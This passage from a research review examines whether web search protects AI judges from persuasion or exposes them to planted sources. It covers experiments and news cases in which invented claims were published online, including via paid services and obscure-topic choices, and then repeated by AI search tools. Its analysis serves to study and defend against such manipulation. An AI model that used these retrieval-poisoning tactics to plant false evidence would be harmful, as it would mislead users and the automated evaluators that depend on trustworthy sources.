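The best result in Findeis and colleagues' study came from letting judges run code. For each of 310 competition programming problems, they paired a correct program with a failing one written by GPT-4. Judges without tools chose the correct program 26 to 42 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, possibly because they preferred the style of code written by a model. With code execution, the ArenaHard judge improved from 38 to 72 per cent. The view that search protects a judge is most convincing here, because a test run shows whether a program works regardless of how good it looks, and no outside publisher can influence the result.

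Checking helped less in other areas, for different reasons:

- **Hard maths problems.** One dataset consisted of 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. Judges with tools were right only about 56 per cent of the time, and the ArenaHard judge did better without them. Code can do the arithmetic, but the judge still has to translate the problem into code, and GPT-4o had already failed to solve these problems. On a different set of 483 maths problems, tools raised the same judge from 88 to 93 per cent.
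- **Easy programming problems.** GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97 per cent of the time, and tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code-running process introduced errors of its own. When a judge rarely makes mistakes, even a slightly unreliable check can do more harm than good.
- **General conversation and safety.** Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, mainly because the system decided in 74 per cent of cases that no tool was useful. When it did use one, it sometimes fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate reply, although the correct choice was the refusal.

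Findeis and colleagues examined 30 failures from the last group. In 18 of them, the judge was wrong both with and without tools, so the tools hadn't caused the error but couldn't fix it either.

Badshah and colleagues reviewed 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human raters, and misusing good evidence was also the most common problem there. In 32 per cent of the cases, SAGE found accurate evidence but misread it or reasoned badly. For example, it accepted Guglielmo Marconi as the first person to communicate by wireless telegraphy, although the evidence it found credited him with the first practical system. In another 23 per cent, SAGE misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing.

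Missing evidence accounted for 15 per cent of the errors and conflicting evidence for 7 per cent. In a further 13 per cent, the evidence was unclear and the judge invented a justification. It once concluded that Sarah Michelle Gellar had starred in *Roseanne*, though nothing in the search results supported this. The published categories add up to only 90 per cent, but they suggest that better sources alone would have prevented a minority of the errors.

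These failures matter for persuasion because an argument can influence both whether a judge looks for a document and how it interprets one. If a judge confuses "first practical system" with "first" without encouragement, a persuader could encourage the same confusion, though neither study tested this.

### Longer answers and a newer judge

SAGE can write its first query from the question because its candidate answers are short and usually make one main claim. A long answer may contain many claims that the question doesn't mention, so the judge has to search for them directly. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) describes a judge that splits an answer into claims and writes two queries for each, partly to reduce the risk of finding only pages that agree with the claim. The judge then sends the queries to several search engines and labels each claim as factual or not.

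This loses SAGE's protection in the first round, because the writer of the answer also supplies the material for every query. Two queries about the same claim may return more varied results, but both are still based on what the writer chose to assert. Fang and Mackenzie did not test whether a writer could exploit this.

On 50 answers with an average of 3.2 claims each, FactSearch labelled 91 per cent of claims correctly with GPT-4 and 93 per cent with the newer GPT-5.2. Two methods in which a model checked its own answers without search scored 77 and 80 per cent. Those two scores come from a 2023 paper by other researchers, so the prompts and procedure differed as well as the access to search. GPT-5.2 was also not tested without search. The results show that a newer model can judge accurately with search, but not how much of that accuracy comes from searching.

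FactSearch often had trouble when respectable sources disagreed about a claim. Fang and Mackenzie found that it tends to label such claims as not factual, which they consider the safer mistake because a person can check the claim afterwards. That is reasonable when someone reviews the rejected claims, but automated training or ranking may include no such review, and a true claim with one prominent dissenter would then score lower.

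### What chatbots add to the evidence

Audits of chatbots with web access also test whether search helps a model resist false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation, regularly tests leading chatbots with prompts based on claims it has shown to be false. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) covers an audit of ten chatbots. In the year before the audit, developers had given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer prompts. These changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation. The audit can't isolate the effect of search because the two changes happened together, and answering more prompts would by itself give a chatbot more chances to be right or wrong.

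The task resembles a judge's in that the chatbot receives a false claim and can challenge or repeat it. But the chatbot hasn't been told to grade anything. It is trying to help a user, who may have written the prompt as if the claim were true, and it can hedge or change the subject, while a judge has to choose. A judge with clear instructions to look for errors might therefore do better with the same search results. NewsGuard also picks claims that are already circulating online, so a search may find the false claim repeated on many pages. This makes its test harder than SAGE's in a way that is relevant to persuasion.

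Search can make a model less accurate even when nobody is spreading misinformation. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), which studies when models should use tools, gives examples from several models whose answers became less factual with search. Asked about "Sky Blue", the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 1 for factuality without search and lower with it. These models were answering questions rather than judging, and the examples don't establish how common such losses are. The losses match the pattern on TriviaQA and the easy programming problems, where a system that was already right had little to gain from checking and could still be misled by what it found.

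## The view that search exposes a judge to planted sources

In the experiments that favour search, nobody had tampered with the web pages, but a persuader has every reason to do so. The argument that search makes a judge easier to mislead has three premises:

1. Anyone can publish on the web.
2. Search tools retrieve some of what they publish.
3. Models believe much of what they retrieve.

If a persuader can easily publish a page, and the judge finds it and believes it, then a persuader who can't win by argument can supply the evidence instead. Publishing is about as easy as this view requires, but whether a model finds and believes a page depends heavily on what else exists on the subject.

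### How invented claims reached AI answers

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Anthropic's Claude either detected the false claims or was slower to pick them up.

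For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University ran a more systematic version of this test on ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google AI. They used ordinary accounts to post articles on nine sites that the tools already cited often. The articles contained invented names and numbers that none of the tools had produced beforehand, so the researchers could recognise their own material in later answers. They compared the tools' answers to questions before and after the posts went up, but did not test the tools as judges.

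According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, the articles covered a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a fictional keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The researchers asked every tool five questions a day about each topic for a week. The table counts answers from the day a tool first linked to one of the articles, and leaves out tools that never did.

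| Topic | Tools that linked to a post | Answers with a link | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Made-up keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

Across all tools and the whole week, 176 of 1,004 answers linked to a post, and 129 of those were about the made-up concept. Most answers about the other two topics did not link to a post.

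Linking to a page doesn't show that a tool accepted its claims. Perplexity linked to the posts in 13 of its 35 answers about the concept without repeating any planted details, while the Chinese chatbot Doubao repeated a planted detail in 23 of 35. Even repeating a detail is weak evidence that the tool accepted it, because Liu and colleagues recorded only whether the detail appeared, so an answer that questioned it would presumably count too. These figures measure how often a judge would encounter planted material, but they don't measure how often its verdict would change.

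### Publishing is easier than getting found

Liu and colleagues also tried to open accounts and post on 22 sites connected to sources that the tools cite. They rated 15 as having low or medium barriers to both, and 18 put new posts online within minutes or with no visible delay. On average, about eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. Posting is harder on some important sites. Reddit, the most-cited site for Google AI and Grok, requires users to build up a reputation and has strict rules for deleting posts.

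Persuaders can also pay someone else to publish for them. The researchers paid $14 to a company that sells visibility in AI answers, and it placed 13 posts about an invented imaging technique within 28 minutes. Within about another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated planted details. A single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often.

Publishing an article online does not guarantee that a tool will cite it, though. In another test, the researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places, and put one of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. The tools cited the article on the often-cited site first every time. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any tool cited it, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog drew no citation within a week. Germain's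 personal website did much better with one article. His site may have ranked better with search engines, or his topic may have had less competition, but we can't tell which from these tests.

Posting more articles on a well-chosen site seems to help, with diminishing returns. Total links rose from 24 for a topic with one article to 128 for a topic with 20. Each article count was tested on a different invented topic, so the topics could account for part of the rise.

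Removing a planted page doesn't immediately remove its influence. The researchers deleted their original articles after 11 days, and some tools were still citing them when the test ended four days later. A judge searching during that time could rely on a deleted source that nobody could check afterwards.

### One false article in an invented web

These tests on the live web don't show how much damage a planted page does when the model can also find the truth. Shrey Shah and Levent Ozgur of Microsoft measured this in *The Synthetic Web*. They used a language model to generate four miniature webs, each with about 20 sites, and filled them with thousands of linked articles about invented events. They therefore knew which claims were true in each web, and could be fairly sure that no model had learned the answers in training. They made 43 per cent of the sites unreliable, so even the ordinary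 search results contained some misinformation.

The questions covered facts, comparisons, timelines and evaluations, and each had an exact answer. Shah and Ozgur threw out every question that a strong model could answer without tools, which left 587. Each of six OpenAI models then attempted every question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with manipulated ones. In the manipulated condition, the researchers put one false article at the top of the model's first search results. The article was about the subject of the question and contradicted the correct answer with convincing details, such as invented statistics or studies. The models could search again and open other articles almost without limit.

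| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results (%) | Accuracy, false article first (%) | Tool calls per question, ordinary | Tool calls per question, false article first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, scored close to zero in both conditions. They almost never used the tools, so their results are not evidence about the effect of planted sources.

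Search effort hardly changed, although one would expect a model that noticed a contradiction between sources to look further. GPT-4o made about one tool call per question, and since searching and opening an article are separate calls, it must usually have answered from the titles and snippets alone. GPT-5's result is more worrying because it looked at several things and still answered wrongly. On one question about the order of regulatory events, it got the order wrong even after 162 tool calls.

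The models also remained confident. Shah and Ozgur calculated the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which for GPT-5 grew from about 30 to 64 percentage points. The figures suggest that its average confidence fell only from roughly 95 to 82 per cent while its accuracy fell by 47 points. A developer who used stated confidence to decide which answers to check would miss most of these errors.

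People answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with ordinary search results and 93 per cent when the false article came first. The human sample was small and came from only one of the four worlds, so the exact gap between people and models is uncertain. Still, these scores show that the false article didn't make the questions unanswerable.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat the top result as the most trustworthy. That is plausible, but they report results only for a false article in first place. Without results for the same article in, say, fifth place, readers can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its convincing details. To measure default behaviour, they also didn't tell the models to compare sources or check who had published them. A better prompt or a model newer than GPT-5 might help.

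The false article also seems to have had a far larger effect than the single page with forged authority in Chen and colleagues' tests, though the two studies aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues count endorsements of a product and this study counts wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' agents may have been harder to mislead because they could draw on what they had learned about real products and websites, whereas a model can't know the reputation of anything in an invented web.

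One limit on what the experiment shows about judges is that the models answered questions and did not assess anyone else's answers. A judge starts with a specific claim to test, which might make it more alert to contradictions or might lead it to stop as soon as it finds a page that agrees. Researchers have already demonstrated targeted poisoning of automated fact-checkers, which do give verdicts on claims.

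The other limit is the choice of questions. Shah and Ozgur had removed those that a strong model could answer unaided, so a model without search would have got very few of the rest right. GPT-5 scored 18.2 per cent with a false article at the top, which was probably still better than it would have done without search. The experiment therefore shows that a planted source does harm, but not that search does. The comparison could turn out differently for a judge that only has to choose between "true" and "false", because it would be right about half the time by guessing. If a planted article misled the judge as often as it misled GPT-5, the judge would do better without search on those questions. Whether search is worth having overall would then depend on how often planted articles turn up.

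### Why topics with few existing pages are easiest to manipulate

The hot-dog ranking and the Cactus Gravity Protocol both concerned subjects that nobody else had written about. Gizmodo found that Google's record of public interest in hot-dog-eating journalists was flat. On such a topic, a planted page has no competitors, so even an obscure one can rank near the top of the search results. The judge finds nothing that contradicts it, even after searching again, and probably has no prior belief about the subject because it wasn't in the judge's training text.

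Later events in the hot-dog case fit this explanation. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article claiming she had won a later contest, but the AI answer she was trying to change still named Germain as champion. Germain told Scientific American that this was probably mainly because so many pages mentioned him by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. When Gizmodo tried the question, however, Google's summary said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT, when pressed, dismissed the story as a hoax. The new coverage could explain these answers, but so could a correction by the companies.

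The keyboard in the Fudan experiment was as fictional as the Cactus Gravity Protocol, but it may not be a true counterexample, because many pages about real keyboards can answer the shopping questions asked about it. Only the researchers' posts can answer a question about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. Being a product doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Liu and colleagues also posted about ten other invented topics, including some products, and for nine of them at least three of the ten tools returned a link or a planted detail. But they couldn't isolate the cause of the keyboard's failure, because the topic, the amount of competing material and the type of question all changed together.

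Falsehoods that journalists already follow closely are the opposite extreme. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. This is good evidence that models don't simply accept whatever is online, though it doesn't show how they would treat a new falsehood that no one has debunked.

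Many of a judge's questions are about well-covered subjects, and the persuader often can't choose the question. The persuader can still manipulate what the judge finds by choosing details of the answer that no one else has written about. For example, an answer about a common disease could rest on a study that doesn't exist, and a search for that study's name would return only pages by whoever invented it.

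### People who search to check the news

This problem has a human precedent. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans acted as judges, rating recent news articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The researchers compared ratings made with and without an instruction to search online, using professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same articles as the standard. They planted no pages, so any misleading pages were already on the web.

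In the first and last experiments, one group searched and another did not. In the other three, each person gave a verdict before searching and another afterward. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of articles that people rated as true.

| Articles | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| Popular news, up to 48 hours old | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| Popular news, up to 48 hours old, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 |
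| The same articles three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| News about COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| Popular news, up to 72 hours old, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. It often made them more likely to believe true ones too, although the increases of 2.1 and 3.0 points could be due to chance. In the two experiments with separate groups, the effect on true articles was at least as large as the effect on false ones. Searching could therefore make someone who reads mostly true news more accurate overall, but also more likely to believe a false story.

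In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of the people who had correctly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching. That was about three times the rate among people who had wrongly believed the article, 5.8 per cent of whom switched to "false or misleading".

For the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record participants' Google results. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site for 38 per cent of participants, compared with 15 per cent for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't assign the results at random, so people who got worse results may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if unreliable sources caused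 the increase in belief.

The wording of a search strongly affected whether it returned an unreliable site. About 9 per cent of searches reused the article's headline or URL, and 77 per cent of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. Part of that gap arose because some searches returned the original article, but with that article excluded the figures were still 57 and 18 per cent. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63 per cent returned an unreliable site, while none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" did.

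This supports Badshah and colleagues' decision to keep the candidate answer out of SAGE's first query. It also complicates the idea that wide coverage of a topic protects a judge. Searching increased belief in false articles about COVID-19, the most heavily reported subject in the world at the time, and in false articles that were months old, which fact-checkers had had time to address. A search for a distinctive phrase such as "engineered famine" can miss all that coverage.

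### Can search companies keep planted pages out?

The risk would shrink if search engines removed planted pages before a judge saw them. On May 15, 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policy. The old definition of spam covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google into ranking content highly, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate the AI-written responses in Google's search results (Search Engine Land). Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land (2026), the change clarified the policy and introduced no new rules.

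The policy is difficult to enforce. Germain's page looked like any other light-hearted blog post, and it contained nothing a spam filter could have used to detect that the contest was invented. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites research from Cornell Tech on why such manipulation is hard to stop at the source. Four months after the change, in Daily Maverick's *We worried AI would make things up* (2026), the marketer Felix Norton described how he had jokingly declared himself South Africa's leading expert on visibility in AI answers on LinkedIn. Three days after the post, Google's summaries were repeating the claim as fact. Norton sells this kind of service, so he has an interest in making it look effective, but the episode closely resembles Germain's.

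A common commercial tactic, in which a company publishes a list of the best products and puts its own first, shows some signs of becoming less effective. Lily Ray, the search specialist who gave Germain the idea for his test, found that Google's AI summaries had cut their citations of such lists by 38 per cent. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, adds that 83 per cent of AI answers citing these lists didn't mention the company that published them. As in the Fudan experiment, getting cited was much easier than getting the intended message across.

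Google's policy applies only to its own results, and a judge may use a different pool of sources. *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM*, a French article from October 2026, describes an experiment in which someone filled a website with more than 50,000 pages of invented statistics. Google dropped almost all of the pages from its index within a month, but ChatGPT and other models kept citing them for seven months. By then, real companies and academic publications had linked to the site, so a judge that avoided the original pages could still have retrieved the same invented numbers from more reputable sources.

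## The view that the effect depends on the judge's knowledge and the sources it searches

On the third view, whether search protects a judge from persuasion or exposes it to more depends on the judge's knowledge and the sources it searches. A judge that can already answer correctly gains little from searching and may find false claims, while one with no knowledge of the subject has little accuracy to lose. The sources matter as well, because a persuader can publish on the open web much more easily than in an archive with editors.

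### Four conditions for a fair test

To test this view, researchers would need the same judge to assess the same items with and without search, and in each case with and without a persuader. The results would show whether a persuader reduces the judge's accuracy more when the judge can search, and whether the judge is still more accurate with search than without it.

Most studies cover only two of the four conditions:

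| Study | System tested | No search, no persuader | No search, persuader | Search, no persuader | Search, persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badshah and colleagues | Judge | Yes | | Yes | |
| Findeis and colleagues | Judge | Yes | | Yes | |
| Hwang and colleagues | Judge | Yes | Yes | | |
| *Jagged Judges* | Judge | Yes | Yes | | |
| Chen and colleagues | Recommendation agent | | | Yes | Yes |
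| *The Synthetic Web* | Question-answering agent | | | Yes | Yes |

No published study appears to cover all four for a judge that searches the web. A full test would also have to control how often the persuader is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a small Qwen model judged claims about Covid and the climate after hearing from a consultant. Their accuracy rose when the consultant argued for the correct answer and fell sharply when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

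If the persuader only plants pages, three conditions are enough, because the pages can't affect a judge that doesn't search. The closest study, *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), asked eight models to label 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates as true or false, and scored the labels against the ratings of PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. The models judged the claims from memory, then with one or five Reddit posts chosen by a retrieval system, and finally with only misleading posts. Nobody had planted the posts, and the models didn't write their own searches. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models.

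| Model | No posts | One post | Five posts | Only misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

All eight models were less accurate with retrieved posts than without them, even though the collection contained more helpful posts than misleading ones. Nearly three quarters of the posts were unrelated to the claim's truth. Knowledge didn't protect the models from misleading posts, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate from memory and lost the most accuracy.

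The last column is close to a worst case. Zeng and colleagues labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, so they had selected posts known to fool a model. Reddit is also a poor source for checking politicians' claims. The results are compatible with the large gains from search that Badshah and colleagues found, because the judge in Badshah's study could search the whole web for simple facts.

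### When search is worth the risk

Whether search helps overall depends on how often planted sources reach the judge. Let *e*₀ be the judge's error rate without search when it faces a persuader. Let *e*₁ be its error rate with search when no planted source arrives, *e*₂ its error rate when one does, and *q* the chance that one arrives. The searching judge's overall error rate is then:

(1 − *q*)*e*₁ + *q* *e*₂ = *e*₁ + *q*(*e*₂ − *e*₁)

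If *e*₁ is below *e*₀ and *e*₀ is below *e*₂, this is lower than *e*₀ only when:

*q* < (*e*₀ − *e*₁) / (*e*₂ − *e*₁)

Suppose the judge is wrong 40 per cent of the time without search, 20 per cent with clean results and 80 per cent with a planted source. Search then reduces the judge's errors if planted sources reach it in fewer than (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or one third, of cases.

The formula doesn't apply in two cases. If clean results don't improve on the judge's own knowledge, search isn't worth any risk of planted sources. If the judge does better with a planted source than without search, search reduces errors no matter how often it returns planted sources.

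GPT-5's results in *The Synthetic Web* almost certainly fit the second situation. Its error rate was 0.35 with ordinary results and 0.82 when a false article ranked first. *e*₀ should be close to 1 because the researchers kept only questions that need tools. The formula then gives a break-even point of about 1.4, which is above the maximum probability of 1.

If a judge could guess between "true" and "false" but had GPT-5's error rates when searching, its break-even point would be (0.50 − 0.35) / (0.82 − 0.35), or about 32 per cent.

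For GPT-4o in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the break-even point was much lower. Its error rate was 0.33 from memory, 0.35 with one retrieved post and 0.54 with only misleading posts. The reported chance of retrieving a misleading post was 21 per cent. If that applies to all the claims, GPT-4o's error rate with other posts was about 0.30 and the break-even point was about 11 per cent. But the reported chance may apply only to the 30 per cent of claims that had a misleading post, because it rises to 45 per cent with five posts. In that case, GPT-4o would have done slightly worse with the other posts than from memory, so retrieval would have raised its error rate even without the misleading ones.

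A single value of *q* can also be falsely reassuring, because persuaders choose their subjects. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, answers about the made-up concept linked to planted posts far more often than answers about programmers' jobs did. Search could therefore help a judge on average but hurt it on the questions a persuader cares about.

### When a judge should have said "I don't know"

An accuracy score counts a withheld verdict the same as a wrong one. This can make search look better than it is, because the score doesn't fall when a judge that would have withheld its verdict finds a planted page and gives a confident wrong one instead.

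Suppose the illustrative judge's 40 per cent error rate without search consists of 10 per cent wrong verdicts and 30 per cent withheld ones, and that it always gives a verdict when it can search. If a withheld verdict is half as harmful as a wrong one, the judge's effective error rate without search is 0.10 + 0.30/2 = 0.25. The break-even point then falls from one third to (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or one twelfth.

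*The Synthetic Web* found that GPT-5's stated confidence was less accurate when a false article came first in its search results. The study used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that always stated 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25. GPT-5 scored 0.33 with ordinary results and 0.59 with the false article first. A model without search that got every question wrong would still score a perfect 0 if it stated 0 per cent confidence in each answer. The study didn't test whether GPT-5 would state such low confidence without search.

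Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested how search affects whether a model declines to answer. They compared nine question-answering models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent but lowered correct refusals on the unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent.

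More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate of correct refusals dropped from 61 to 28 per cent. Across the other eight models the average fall was about 2.5 percentage points, so search alone does little to stop most models from declining questions they can't answer.

The search results made a much bigger difference. When every relevant document suggested an answer to an unanswerable question, six models correctly declined to answer only 16 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with 89 to 99 per cent when every relevant document indicated that there was no answer. The researchers grouped the questions by what the search found, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. But a planted page about an invented subject suggests an answer where there is none, and few pages state that something is unknown.

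When Xie and colleagues told the six models that declining to answer was acceptable, correct refusals rose by 10 percentage points and accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points. A judge that may return "not enough evidence" should therefore be safer than one that must choose, although the study did not include attempts to mislead the models.

### Curated sources and the PolitiFact study

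A developer can lower *q* by limiting the judge to sources that a persuader can't easily add to. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of such a curated pool. The study had 15 models judge political claims with and without search, but it included no persuader. PolitiFact had rated each claim on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", its label for ridiculous falsehoods. The models had to predict the rating or say that they lacked enough information. The main results cover 6,137 claims.

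For the curated condition, the researchers built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the few that best matched the claim. They scored the models by macro F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the model finds. For each label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

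Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For example, the best system never used "Pants on Fire" wrongly but found only 64 per cent of those claims, so its F1 for that label was 0.78. The table gives macro F1 for the four models that the researchers tested with web search, using six summaries in the curated conditions.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
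|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but this is an average of large gains for the GPT models and small losses for the Gemini models. Without the summaries, the two Gemini models together linked to a web page in only 14 answers, so they may have searched very little. The GPT models with search are also separate versions from those without it, so search may not account for their whole gain.

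The study's main result is that the summaries raised macro F1 by 233 per cent on average. This average mostly compares the summaries with models answering from memory, because 31 of its 35 figures start from a model without web search. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with search, the summaries raised the score by 21 and 42 per cent. Percentage gains are also largest for the models that started lowest. One Llama model improved by 351 per cent but scored only 0.66, less than GPT-4o with ordinary web search.

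A more serious objection is that each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98 per cent of claims, the six summaries supplied included that of the matching article, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the label. Answers were also scored against PolitiFact's ratings, so a model would get credit for copying a mistaken one. The experiment shows that models can look up a fact-check, but it is weak evidence that they can judge a claim from good sources. A version without the verdicts would have tested this better, but the researchers didn't run one.

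The comparison with web search still has some value despite the objection, because the same verdicts were available online. GPT-4o with web search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46 per cent of its answers. Part of the database's advantage was therefore that it supplied existing fact-checks far more reliably than web search did. This is useful in practice because politicians repeat claims, and a fact-checking system should recognise claims that someone has already checked.

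A curated pool of sources is much less useful for a new claim, the kind a persuader would probably choose. When the matching summary was missing, the models often gave a rating anyway instead of responding that they lacked information. Curation can keep planted pages out, but it doesn't stop a judge from ruling on a subject that the pool doesn't cover.

Curated sources may also make little difference when ordinary search already finds the answer. Xie and colleagues gave six models the same questions with four source pools. Accuracy on answerable questions was 71.4 per cent with a current copy of Wikipedia, 71.1 per cent with a 2018 copy, 70.1 per cent with a noisy collection of web pages and 72.3 per cent with live web search. The models correctly refused to answer least often with live web search, at 46.5 per cent compared with 50.2 per cent for current Wikipedia. On questions like these,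 the main reason to prefer a curated pool would be protection from planted pages, which this experiment didn't test.

### Search providers return different evidence

Two judges with web search may draw on quite different parts of the web. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent answer 100 difficult questions with each of three commercial search services, keeping the instructions and the tool for opening pages the same. The agent was not acting as a judge, and nobody had manipulated the search results.

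| Number of questions out of 100 | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answered correctly | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Search results supported the right answer before the agent opened a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| At least one search result contradicted the right answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

Although the totals were similar, the questions the agent answered correctly varied widely by service. It answered only 10 correctly with each of the three services, but 44 with at least one. Selvam and Ghosh ran each service once, so some of that variation could be chance, and 100 questions are too few to show that the services are equally accurate. Brave also returned much more text than the others, so its results had more opportunities to include the answer.

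More evidence did not always help the agent. In one case, it had to count the seasons that the television coach Blake Shelton had won between 2015 and 2023. One Brave search result listed the five relevant seasons, but others mentioned his nine wins overall, and the agent answered nine without opening a page. A persuader could try to cause similar confusion by repeating a true but irrelevant number.

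In other tests, the choice of search provider changed accuracy. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) reports that an agent solved 57 per cent of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, with Brave and 64 per cent with Tavily. Badshah and colleagues' judge, however, was less accurate with Tavily than with Brave or a third service. Different settings may explain part of this reversal. In the GAIA test, Tavily supplied model-written page summaries, which often saved the agent from opening the pages, and a model-written answer based on all the results. A judge that relies on such an answer depends on another model to detect any planted source.

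Better sources can sometimes make up for a weaker model. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model without step-by-step reasoning did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model did with a worse one. The paper also graded 3,996 web sources from 12 systems for relevance, accuracy, authority and other qualities. The search tool Gensee scored very well for relevance but lower for the authority of its sources and the accountability of their authors and owners. This is risky for a judge because a persuader can make a page relevant just by writing about the right subject, while a reputation takes much longer to build.

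## Do searching judges follow the evidence or their first answer?

A judge might settle on an answer and then search for pages that support it. Search would then do little to change its verdict, whether the first answer was right or wrong. Or it might adopt the claims in the pages it finds, in which case search can correct a wrong first answer, but a planted source can also overturn a right one.

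Most judges probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a judge's prior is right in a share *a* of cases, and the pages it finds point to the right verdict in a share *c*. It follows the pages in a share *f* of cases, chosen regardless of which is right, and otherwise keeps its prior. Its accuracy is then:

*fc* + (1 − *f*)*a*

If a judge's first answer is right 60 per cent of the time (*a*) and the pages it finds support the right answer 85 per cent of the time (*c*), its accuracy depends on how often it follows the pages (*f*). A judge that follows them 90 per cent of the time is right in about 83 per cent of cases, and one that follows them 20 per cent of the time is right in 65 per cent. If planted sources cut *c* to 40 per cent, the first judge's accuracy falls to 42 per cent and the second's to 56 per cent. Most of the evidence about *f* comes from agents that answer questions, not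 from judges.

### When the supporting documents are missing

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions with short answers that are hard to find online. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), six models tried these questions without tools, and each answered between 20 and 45 per cent of them correctly at least once in four attempts. Much of a high score on a search benchmark can therefore come from memory.

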